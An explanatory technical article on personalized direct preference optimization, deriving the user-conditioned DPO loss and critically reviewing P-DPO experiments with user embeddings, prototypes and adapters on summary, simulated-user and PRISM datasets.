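# User-conditioned direct preference optimization: learning individual preferences with user embeddings and adapters

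## Why does ordinary DPO learn the majority's preference?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a generative model, most often a language model, on people's choices between pairs of outputs. User-conditioned DPO is a family of variants that also give the model a representation of the person it is answering, such as a learned vector or a small set of extra weights, so two people who type the same request can get different answers. Researchers introduced it in 2024 to fix one property of ordinary DPO, which treats all the labels in its training data as if one person had given them. As a little algebra shows, when people disagree, this assumption leads the model to learn preferences close to the majority's.

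### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two outputs for it, and a mark showing which output a person liked better. The mark carries no score, so some model of choice has to connect it with an underlying quantity. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one output to another is the logistic function of the difference:

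$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

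Before DPO, developers used such labels in two stages, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with high reward. The second stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

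Here $\pi$ is the policy, which is the model in training treated as a probability distribution over outputs, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it discourages the policy from always giving the same high-scoring answer.

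Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning are both unnecessary. They start from the exact solution of the penalised objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one, and because it runs over every possible output, it is too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

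$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The next step is to put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. With a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains of an output's reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two policies, known as the implicit reward:

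$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Write $y_w$ for the winner of a pair and $y_l$ for the loser. Maximising the likelihood of the labels then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Training raises the implicit reward of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the current policy ranks most wrongly. Because this reward is computed from the policy, making the policy depend on the user also makes the reward depend on the user.

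### The assumption about people

The loss has no place for the identity of the person who chose. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call the resulting assumption preference uniformity: for every person $u$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x).$$

They consider the assumption that all users share the same preferences reasonable for things most people want, such as factual accuracy and safety, but doubtful for style. They give two short lemmas on what happens when the assumption is false.

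One lemma shows that if several people label the same pair and its reward gap can take any value, the best-fitting probability $p$ that $y_1$ is preferred equals the share of labels favouring $y_1$. With $k$ of $n$ labels in favour of $y_1$, the loss is $-k\log p - (n-k)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = k/n$. Li and colleagues describe this as majority voting, which is a slight overstatement because the fitted probability still preserves the minority's share. The minority's preference is lost later, when the policy turns that probability into text.

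The other lemma compares two groups. Let the majority make up a share $m$ of the labels and choose $y_1$ with probability $a$, while the minority chooses it with probability $b$. The pooled probability is $ma + (1-m)b$. It misses the majority's true value by $(1-m)|a-b|$ and the minority's by $m|a-b|$. The smaller group therefore gets the worse fit, and its error grows as the other group grows. (The lemma as printed claims a strict inequality even for groups of equal size, where the two errors are in fact the same.)

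### Seventy against thirty

Suppose 70% of people always prefer the longer of two answers and 30% always prefer the shorter. Ordinary DPO fits a probability of 0.7 that a person prefers the longer one. The true probability is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, so the model is off by 0.3 for the first group and by 0.7 for the second.

Fitting 0.7 requires a difference in implicit reward of $\text{logit}(0.7) = \log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so the log-ratios must differ by $0.85/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this difference is about 8.5, which multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by roughly 4,800. The table shows the result for a reference policy that gives the two answers equal probability.

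| β | Log-ratio gap | Longer answer's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 99.98% |

So at a low $\beta$, a 70% vote becomes a near-certainty in the output. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analysed the same closed-form solution and found that output shares match vote shares only when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform. A non-uniform reference policy can raise or lower the majority's share. If the starting model favours the shorter answer nine to one, then at $\beta = 1$ the longer one gets only about 21% after training, even with 70% of the vote. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from real models, the reference probabilities were often close to 0 or 1. They call the extreme case, in which the minority preference almost disappears from the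 output, preference collapse.

Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term, so that the model's output distribution matches the split in people's preferences. That is a sensible goal for a model that has to reflect a population, but it does little for individuals. If 70% of people prefer long answers, a perfectly matched model would give a long answer seven times in ten, even to the people who want short ones.

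Li and colleagues ran a version of the example on real text, using pairs of summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which records the worker behind each label. They kept the ten most active workers and replaced the labels so that seven workers always chose the longer summary and three always chose the shorter. The majority supplied 71% of the 23,299 training comparisons. After ordinary DPO on a 6-billion-parameter model, with $\beta = 0.5$, the implicit reward agreed with majority workers' labels 74.8% of the time and with minority workers' labels 25.1% of the time. These figures add up to almost 100% because the two groups always disagree. A perfect fit to the vote would have produced 100% and 0%, because a 0.7 probability of preferring the longer summary ranks it first every time. Presumably the network learned the length rule imperfectly from contradictory labels.

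### Why more data does not help

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that collecting more labels does not fix this. They assume a population of several types, each following a Bradley–Terry model with its own reward. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models is generally not a Bradley–Terry model, so no single reward can reproduce the pooled choices across all pairs, and the fitted reward can only approximate them.

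With unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward ranks outputs by Borda count, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the output to a random alternative from the dataset. This ranking can differ from one based on average reward. In one hypothetical example, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and a third mildly like medium ones. Long and short summaries both earn more reward on average than medium ones, yet DPO ranks medium first. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the dataset contains. In another example with three answers, one is nobody's favourite, and raising its share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Shirali and colleagues calculated that, among 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, a change in sampling could reorder the options in 306 and change the top option in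 136.

Ordinary DPO also loses information about how strongly people feel. Suppose 90% of people slightly prefer answer B to answer A (reward 1 against 0.5), while the other 10% find B offensive (−10 against 0.5). A has the higher average reward, at 0.5 against −0.1, but about 56% of the labels favour B, and DPO follows the labels. The labels would also favour B 56% of the time if everybody had the same faint preference for it, with a reward gap of about 0.24. No number of anonymous labels can distinguish these two populations. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, without information about annotators, no algorithm can guarantee to recover the ranking by average reward, even with a probability only slightly above chance.

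They target average reward because they want the best single policy for everyone. They defend that aim for systems that cannot tell who is asking, and for questions where shared standards of truth or safety matter more than taste. But even the best single policy has only one distribution of answers per prompt. In the 70/30 example, making the longer answer more likely serves one group better and the other worse. To serve both groups, a policy must take the person as an input.

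### What an annotator identifier adds

Each record $(x, y_w, y_l)$ gains a fourth entry $u$, which can be as simple as an arbitrary number for the person who chose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what can be learned from that number. In the 70/30 population, two people picked at random disagree 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3$). The rate is the same in a uniform population, where everyone picks the longer answer with probability 0.7 on each occasion. But when the same person answers the same question twice, the disagreement rate is zero in the divided population and still 42% in the uniform one. Subtracting the same-person rate from the between-person rate gives the amount of stable disagreement between people, which is the part that personalization can serve and which can't be determined from anonymous labels.

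The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent, given that person's taste. Someone who remembers their first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes noise look like taste. An identifier also cannot separate noise from indifference, because a person with no preference who is forced to choose answers just as a noisy person would. Saravanan and colleagues show that separating the two requires giving annotators the option to abstain. Their experiments use only synthetic data built to match the proofs.

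Shirali and colleagues need only two labels from the same person, possibly on different prompts, to estimate how much rewards vary across the population and approximately correct DPO's loss. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), a later paper on simulated control tasks, does without user identities. Its method predicted users' held-out choices with 78.7% accuracy on a highway task and 93.5% on a reaching task, compared with 70.2% and 54.7% for a single reward model. With identities, accuracy was 84.9% and 93.0%, respectively. Given the impossibility theorem, such a method must rely on extra assumptions about the population or the data, and it is not known whether those carry over to language.

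Even when a dataset identifies its annotators, developers must still decide how to treat those who disagree with the majority. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the identifiers of the 227 annotators in the MultiPref dataset to estimate each one's reliability and gives less weight to those it rates as unreliable, who could include a person with consistent but unusual taste. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) points out that collecting individual preferences also leaves open how to combine them. A personalized model avoids that question only when an answer affects nobody except the person who asked.

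### Two ways to make a model depend on a person

The personalized loss replaces $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, u)$, so $u$ must be able to affect the model's output. Two standard techniques make this possible.

A language model converts each piece of text into a vector before processing it. A soft prompt is a short sequence of extra vectors placed before the text vectors in the model's input. Training adjusts the values of these extra vectors directly, so they need not correspond to any words.

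A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a trainable correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. In their summary experiment, Li and colleagues combined a separate soft prompt of ten vectors for each worker with one rank-8 adapter shared by all the workers.

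## How can one model learn a separate vector for each person?

A model can store ten people's preferences in ten soft prompts and a shared adapter, but training with the ordinary DPO loss would not store anything specific to each person. Making the loss depend on the person requires one change at the start of the derivation, and the remaining steps are nearly the same as before.

### One reward per person

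Let the reward depend on the person as well as on the prompt and the output, and apply the Bradley–Terry model to each person separately:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,u) - r(x,y_2,u)\big).$$

The model can now fit two people who always make opposite choices on the same pair. It assumes one reward function per person instead of one for the whole population. That assumption still fails for someone who wants short answers at work and long ones at home, unless the prompt shows which situation they are in.

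The training objective is the old one, averaged over people:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,u)}[r(x,y,u)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,u)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

If the policy can take any form, each combination of prompt and person is a separate problem. For one such combination, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x,u) = \frac{1}{Z(x,u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y,u)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x,u) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y,u)/\beta\big).$$

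With these definitions, the expression in the large brackets becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x,u) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,u)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x,u)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for person $u$. It is the shared reference policy, reweighted by that person's reward.

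Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y,u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x,u).$$

The sum $Z(x,u)$ now varies from person to person as well as from prompt to prompt, but both outputs in a pair share a prompt and a person, so it cancels just as $Z(x)$ did. The cancellation would fail for a pair assembled from two people, such as an answer that one person liked set against an answer that somebody else disliked. With a trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, the implicit reward and the loss are

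$$s_\theta(x,y,u) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,u) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w,u) - s_\theta(x,y_l,u)\big)\big].$$

Any quantity that depends only on the prompt and the person cancels in the same way. The labels therefore show how each person ranks the answers, and how consistently, but not whether one person likes an answer more than another person does.

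### The reference policy is the same for everyone

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ does not depend on $u$, so it is the same for every user. Suppose Ana prefers the longer of two answers 90% of the time, and Ben prefers the shorter one equally often. The reward gaps between the longer and shorter answers are then 2.2 for Ana and −2.2 for Ben. At $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds of the longer answer by 81 for Ana and divides them by 81 for Ben. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, Ana gets the longer one 98.8% of the time and Ben gets it 1.2% of the time. If the reference policy favours the shorter answer nine to one, those figures fall to 90% for Ana and about 0.1% for Ben. Ana therefore gets her preferred answer less often than Ben gets his, even though their preferences are equally strong, because hers goes against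 the reference policy.

A common reference policy also saves computation, because its probability for an output doesn't depend on the user. A developer can compute it once and reuse it for everyone. But the KL penalty then applies to everything personal in an answer, including adjustments the starting model would have made on its own if given a description of the person.

Training also starts slightly differently than in ordinary DPO, where the policy begins as an exact copy of the reference and every implicit reward is therefore zero. Placing new vectors in front of the text can change the policy's probabilities before any training. If it does, the first updates partly undo that change.

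### How P-DPO builds and trains the embedding

Li and colleagues call their version of this loss personalized DPO, or P-DPO. The identifier can be an account number, which a system assigns without asking anybody for personal details. A table converts the identifier into a user embedding:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u.$$

The shared part $e_0$ is the generic embedding, and $o_u$ is the person's own offset. Each consists of $T$ vectors of the same length as the model's word vectors, and their sum serves as a soft prompt. GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model in the summary experiment, has word vectors of 4,096 numbers, so an offset of ten vectors adds 40,960 numbers per person.

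Splitting the embedding this way assumes that people have much in common and that each person's offset can capture their differences. If every offset is zero, the method reduces to ordinary DPO with a soft prompt. Li and colleagues also test a variant in which each embedding is a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes.

Some people also supply text about themselves, such as demographic details or stated preferences. The model turns that text into ordinary word embeddings, which go in front of the prompt together with the learned vectors.

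To write the loss compactly, let $\ell(e)$ be the DPO loss on one pair when the embedding $e$ stands before the prompt:

$$\ell(e) = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w,e) - s_\theta(x,y_l,e)\big).$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y,e)$ is the implicit reward from above, with the embedding $e$ in place of the person $u$.

For a pair labelled by person $u$, P-DPO minimises

$$\alpha\,\ell(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell(e_0), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

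The first term trains the model to rank the pair correctly for the person who labelled it. The second term uses the same pair with the identifier removed, as if an unknown person had made the choice. (Both terms keep any text about the person.) Each label therefore trains the model on one person's preferences and on how to treat unknown people. Running the policy during training takes roughly twice as much compute, since each pair has to pass through it with both embeddings.

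The gradients show what each pair changes. Write $g(e)$ for the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the embedding. A pair from person $u$ contributes

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial o_u} = \alpha\, g(e_u), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial e_0} = \alpha\, g(e_u) + (1-\alpha)\, g(e_0), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial o_v} = 0 \;\text{ for } v \ne u.$$

Gradients from both terms update the shared adapter, while the model's original weights stay frozen. Ana's labels never change Ben's offset, but they do affect his answers, because the two share the generic embedding and the adapter. This sharing is the main advantage over training a separate model for each person. The adapter can learn from everybody's labels how to turn a vector into, say, a shorter summary, so each person's own labels are needed only to find the right vector.

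At $\alpha = 0$, the offsets receive no gradient, so the model learns nothing personal. At $\alpha = 1$, the generic embedding $e_0$ is trained only as part of the personal embeddings, so the model is never trained to answer with it alone. The loss also doesn't determine $e_0$, because adding any vector $c$ to $e_0$ and subtracting $c$ from every offset leaves all the personal embeddings, and so the loss, unchanged. The second term in P-DPO removes this ambiguity.

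### Ten annotators with opposite tastes

The main controlled test of P-DPO is the summary experiment from the previous section, in which seven workers always choose the longer summary and three always choose the shorter. Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and went through the training pairs twice. As before, they measured how often the implicit reward agreed with the workers' labels, but they also tested on pairs from workers absent from the training data, for whom the model used the generic embedding. All figures are percentages.

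| Model | Seen workers, pooled | Majority workers | Minority workers | Unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO | 91.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 55.3 |
| P-DPO, one vector per person | 88.8 | 85.9 | 94.2 | 54.9 |
| P-DPO, α = 1 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 54.9 |
| P-DPO, no shared part in the embedding | 88.9 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 54.8 |
| P-DPO, five prototypes | 91.1 | 89.2 | 94.8 | 54.6 |
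| P-DPO, two prototypes | 72.8 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 55.0 |

Accuracy rises most for the minority, from about 25% to more than 90%. It also rises for the majority, by about 14 points, presumably because the embedding separates the two groups, so their labels no longer conflict. Accuracy on the ten workers rose quickly and levelled off before the end of the first pass through the data.

P-DPO serves the minority better than the majority, which is a little odd because the minority has less than half as many labels (6,692 against 16,607). One possible reason is that a language model can lower the scores of long summaries more easily than it can raise them. A summary's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so slightly lowering every word's probability reduces the scores of longer summaries more. These scores can fall without limit, but no word's probability can rise above one.

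Most of the ablations make little difference. Using one vector per person instead of ten lowers performance by about two points, which is unsurprising when the vectors only need to store whether a person prefers long or short summaries. Leaving the shared part out of the personal embeddings lowers performance by a similar amount and slows early training.

Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the best result for seen workers because all the training is then for them. The final accuracy for unseen workers is hardly lower than at $\alpha = 0.5$, but Li and colleagues report that it fluctuated wildly during training. One would expect this when the loss leaves an embedding undetermined. Stopping training at a different moment could have produced a noticeably different model for unseen workers.

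The failure with two prototypes is harder to explain. Two should be enough to describe this population, which contains exactly two kinds of people, yet Li and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of flexibility. The minority's average of 51.2% has a standard error of 9.3 points across only three workers, which suggests that the model served some of them much better than others. The problem seems to be more in the optimisation than in the capacity of the representation.

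A larger run used the forty most active workers, fourteen of whom had the minority preference. P-DPO's pooled accuracy was 93.0%, against 54.9% for ordinary DPO, and its average accuracy for minority workers was 95.1%. The thirty added workers supplied only about 490 training pairs each, compared with thousands per worker in the earlier run. Hundreds of pairs per person can therefore be enough, at least for learning a single preference that many other people in the data share.

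### When the best summary is no summary

Accuracy on preference pairs does not show what the model writes. Li and colleagues had the ten-worker model summarise 50 posts for each worker and counted the words. Summaries for majority workers were considerably longer than the starting model's. For the three minority workers, the model produced the end-of-text token immediately, so the summaries were empty, even though the training data had no empty summaries.

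Li and colleagues had predicted this and count it as a success. They argue that a person who always chooses the shorter text prefers it with probability 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that requires an infinite reward gap between any shorter text and any longer one. No KL penalty can outweigh an infinite gap, so the model should produce the shortest possible text, which is an empty one.

This is convincing evidence that the embedding carries a preference, since the same adapter wrote long summaries for seven people and nothing for three. It is much weaker evidence of what people want. The labels compare only real summaries, so no worker ever chose an empty text over a short one, and somebody who always picks the shorter of two summaries presumably still wants a summary. The model extended a rule beyond the range of choices it was trained on. The 94% accuracy for minority workers doesn't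 reveal this problem, because the held-out pairs also contain only real summaries.

Dividing the labels by person makes this kind of excess more likely. In ordinary DPO, disagreement between people happens to limit the gap, and a gap of 0.85 was enough to fit the pooled 70/30 vote. With an embedding for each person, the model can fit each person's labels separately. Those labels are unanimous, so no finite gap fits them exactly, and the gap keeps widening until training stops.

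The loss also constrains only the difference between the two outputs in a pair. It can fall while both lose probability, provided the longer one loses more, and the lost probability has to go to some other text. An immediate end-of-text token is one place for it to go. Real people are less consistent than the simulated workers, which keeps the best-fitting gap finite, but a person with only a few labels can easily look unanimous by chance. (Li and colleagues also write out a personalized form of IPO, a related loss with a finite target gap.)

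### Six simulated users with richer tastes

Length is easy for a model to detect. For a harder test, Li and colleagues turned to Personalized Soups, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to general instructions under six different descriptions of what to prefer. They treated each description as one user:

- Answers that a primary-school pupil could follow.
- Answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
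- Concise answers.
- Very informative answers with full background.
- Friendly and humorous answers.
- Unfriendly answers.

Each user had between 8,239 and 9,356 comparisons, of which 90% went into training. The model, the 7-billion-parameter Tulu, was trained without the users' descriptions, so it had to learn each user's preferences from the choices, with ten vectors per user and $\beta = 0.1$. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's answers to 50 new instructions with those of three other versions of Tulu, judging each comparison by the relevant user's description.

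| User's preference | Win rate against ordinary DPO | Win rate against Tulu prompted with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 95.9% | 73.5% |
| Expert | 86.7% | 74.4% |
| Concise | 100% | 90.5% |
| Informative | 63.0% | 48.0% |
| Friendly | 100% | 59.1% |
| Unfriendly | 100% | 76.0% |
| Mean | 90.9% | 70.2% |

The third comparison, with the starting model and no description, averaged 88.9%. The large margins over the two impersonal models mostly confirm that the embeddings work. An impersonal model gives the same answer to the user who wants friendliness and the user who wants hostility, so it is bound to lose badly for at least one of them. The narrowest win was for the user who wanted informative answers, possibly because the impersonal models' ordinary style was already close to what that user wanted.

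P-DPO's win over the prompted model is more interesting, because that model had been told in words what the user wanted. Li and colleagues call it an "oracle" that represents the best performance P-DPO could aim for, but P-DPO beat it for five of six users, so it was evidently not an upper limit. One sentence in the prompt is a weak way to instruct a 7-billion-parameter model, while P-DPO had learned from about 8,000 examples of each preference.

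P-DPO also had an advantage that has little to do with personal vectors, because it was trained on the judge's own decisions and the prompted model was not. GPT-4 labelled the training pairs and later judged the results, using the same six descriptions both times. A fairer comparison would be with a model trained by DPO on the same pairs with the description in its input. If P-DPO beat that model, it would show that the learned vector captures something the description leaves out. The 70% figure supports a narrower claim, that training a model on thousands of a judge's choices produces responses the judge prefers more often than describing its criteria does.

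The figures for individual users are also imprecise. The percentages are consistent with 42 to 50 comparisons per user, excluding ties. If so, the friendly user's 59.1% would be 26 wins out of 44, with a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The mean over the six users is well above 50%, with a standard error of 5.5 points.

### Real people, with a handful of labels each

Both of these settings give the method far more data per person than a deployed system could normally expect, as the averages show.

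| Experiment | People in training | Training pairs | Pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, ten workers | 10 | 23,299 | 2,330 |
| TL;DR, forty workers | 40 | 38,065 | 952 |
| Personalized Soups | 6 simulated | about 48,100 | about 8,000 |
| PRISM | fewer than 1,500 | 6,431 | more than 4 |

The labels in the first three rows are also perfectly or almost perfectly consistent, because a rule or a language model produced them. PRISM instead records conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries chose between answers from several chatbots. Li and colleagues made one comparison from each turn of a conversation. The 6,431 training comparisons average somewhat more than 4.3 per person, because some of the 1,500 people were kept out of training.

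For this experiment they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and gave the model text about each person, including demographic details and stated preferences. The ordinary DPO model got the same text, so any advantage for P-DPO should come from what the learned vectors add to it. GPT-4o acted as the judge and was told to play the role of the person. Its prompt contained the person's self-description, their three most important stated preferences, their choices on other turns and their feedback on the conversation being judged.

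Li and colleagues tried three versions of P-DPO, one with individual offsets and two with prototypes. All three won between 60% and 66% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. They also won more than 50% against the answers that the people had originally chosen, compared with 42% for ordinary DPO. Some of those chosen answers came from much stronger models such as GPT-4.

The main test behind these results has only 76 samples from 20 people. If the samples were independent, the 95% interval would be about 49–71% for a win rate of 60% and 55–77% for a win rate of 66%. But they are not independent, because each person contributes nearly four on average. If verdicts for the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the 76 samples carry about as much information as 49 independent ones, and the intervals widen to about 46–74% and 53–79%.

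The scoring rule causes a further problem. It counts a tie as a win for both models, so the two win rates add up to more than 100%, and two equally good models both score above 50%. If a fraction $t$ of the comparisons are ties, the neutral score is $(1+t)/2$:

| Share of ties | Score of two equal models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 65% |

With 20% ties counted as wins, a reported win rate of 60% means that P-DPO won 40% of the comparisons outright and lost 40%. A 66% win rate would then mean 46% outright wins and 34% losses, a modest lead that could easily be due to chance with only 76 samples. The same correction applies to the comparison with the chosen answers, where both sides can score above 50% at once.

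People had picked the answers in that comparison during their own conversations, yet GPT-4o, judging in the role of those same people, often chose the output of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model instead. The small model's output may have suited them better, or GPT-4o may have biases that remain even when it is given a description of the person. Distinguishing between these explanations would require asking the original participants.

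Li and colleagues give one example in which a person wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin. This person had asked for an assistant that was friendly and a good listener outside work and school topics. P-DPO produced a reply about how views on alcohol vary with culture and upbringing, with a question about why the person held theirs. Ordinary DPO produced suggestions for creative writing and conversation games. Li and colleagues consider P-DPO's reply better than both this and the answer the person had chosen, and many readers would probably agree. But the person had preferred that chosen answer, which urged them to drink responsibly, to the others available at the time.

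A clear win over ordinary DPO would not show how much of the gain came from learning individual preferences. P-DPO adds trainable vectors and a two-part loss, either of which could improve its answers for everybody. One test is to give each person in the training set somebody else's vector. If the win rate stayed the same, the vectors would contain little information about individuals, which is a serious possibility because each vector is learned from only a few labels.

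### The same embedding in a reward model

The embedding and the $\alpha$-weighted loss also work in a reward model, which scores outputs without writing any. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward model with other ways of predicting individual preferences on three datasets. The reward model had the highest average accuracy on each dataset, and it beat training a separate reward model for each person by up to 6%. This independently supports sharing weights between people, but only for ranking, and the empty summaries show that a model can rank outputs well and still write poor ones.

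One of the alternatives put the person's identifier into the prompt as text. On Personalized Soups, it failed to learn individual preferences, and extra training data did not help. So the model needs information about who is asking in a form that training can shape, which a dedicated vector provides.

Dong and colleagues also measured how much there was to personalize in each dataset. In Personalized Soups, the users disagree on 100% of the pairs because the dataset's creators set opposite preferences against each other. In TL;DR with its real labels, there is some disagreement among the five most active annotators on 49% of pairs, and the majority's choice matches each individual's label 81% to 87% of the time. Nearly all the methods performed about equally well on this dataset, including the reward model that was not personalized.

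This affects how to interpret the 91% against 59% in P-DPO's TL;DR experiment. The posts and summaries are real, but the conflicting preferences were created with a length rule. An early workshop version of the work by Li and colleagues used the annotators' real preferences and reported better alignment with individuals than impersonal models achieved. The later version replaced those labels with the length rule, so the correct behaviour is known in advance and the possible gain is very large. Natural labels from the same source leave much less room for improvement.

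Dong and colleagues' results, too, show a shared model serving a minority less well. One of their datasets, Personal-LLM, simulates eight users, one of whom agrees with the majority's choice only 33% of the time. A separate reward model served that user well, but the shared model with embeddings did so only partly. In the length experiment, by contrast, the minority was three workers with identical tastes and nearly 6,700 labels between them. A shared model may learn a minority taste more easily when several people hold it, because all their labels adjust the shared weights to fit that taste.

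### What a newcomer gets

A person who was not in the training data has no offset, so the model uses the generic embedding $e_0$ plus any text the person has supplied about themselves. Li and colleagues intend this embedding to behave like ordinary DPO, and in the TL;DR experiment it did. Summaries written with it were about as long as ordinary DPO's, and both were longer than the starting model's. Its accuracy on unseen workers was 55%, which also matched ordinary DPO's. A model that had learned the majority's rule perfectly would have reached only 64%, because 36% of those comparisons came from workers with the opposite preference.

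For new users, P-DPO has the same bias towards the majority as the method it replaces. It adds no harm, and the second half of the loss keeps the generic embedding stable, but a new user who likes short summaries gets long ones. The user's own choices don't change this, because the table has no row for them and the model cannot convert a few comparisons into a vector. Dong and colleagues point out the same limitation in the reward-model version and had to use other methods for their tests with new users.

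A developer could add a row for each new user, freeze everything else and fit the new offset to that user's labels. This would require a separate optimisation for each new user and, with ten vectors in GPT-J, fitting 40,960 numbers to however many comparisons the user was willing to make.

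## What form should a person's representation take?

P-DPO gives each person a vector that can take any value, so it would have to fit 40,960 numbers for a newcomer. Representing a person as a weighted mix of shared prototypes, or as a point in a small preference space, takes far fewer numbers because both approaches assume more about how people differ.

### Free vectors and prototypes

Giving each person a free vector requires the fewest assumptions. Ana's offset can take any value, whatever Ben's is, so the model can store a taste that nobody else has. But it can learn her offset only from her own labels.

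A prototype model assumes that people differ in a few common ways. It stores $K$ shared embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and gives each person $K$ weights:

$$e_u = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\, v_k.$$

Everybody's labels train the prototypes, so a person's own labels only have to determine the weights. If each person has one weight of 1 and the rest are 0 (a one-hot vector), each person belongs to exactly one group. The model then treats everybody in a group as one person, which amounts to ordinary DPO within each group.

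Li and colleagues let the prototype weights be any real numbers, so one prototype could in principle represent two opposite tastes, with weights of 1 and −1. Other methods require weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so a person is a blend of the prototypes and can't be the opposite of one.

For the 1,500 people in PRISM, with ten vectors of width 4,096 each, free embeddings take 1,500 × 10 × 4,096 = 61,440,000 numbers. Ten prototypes take 409,600 numbers and the weights take 15,000, for a total of 424,600, or about 145 times fewer. Low-rank adapters reduce the number of parameters in the same way.

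| Form | Numbers per person | Total for 1,500 people | Total for a million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free vectors | 40,960 | 61.4 million | 41 billion |
| 100 prototypes | 100 | 4.2 million | 104 million |
| 10 prototypes | 10 | 0.42 million | 10.4 million |

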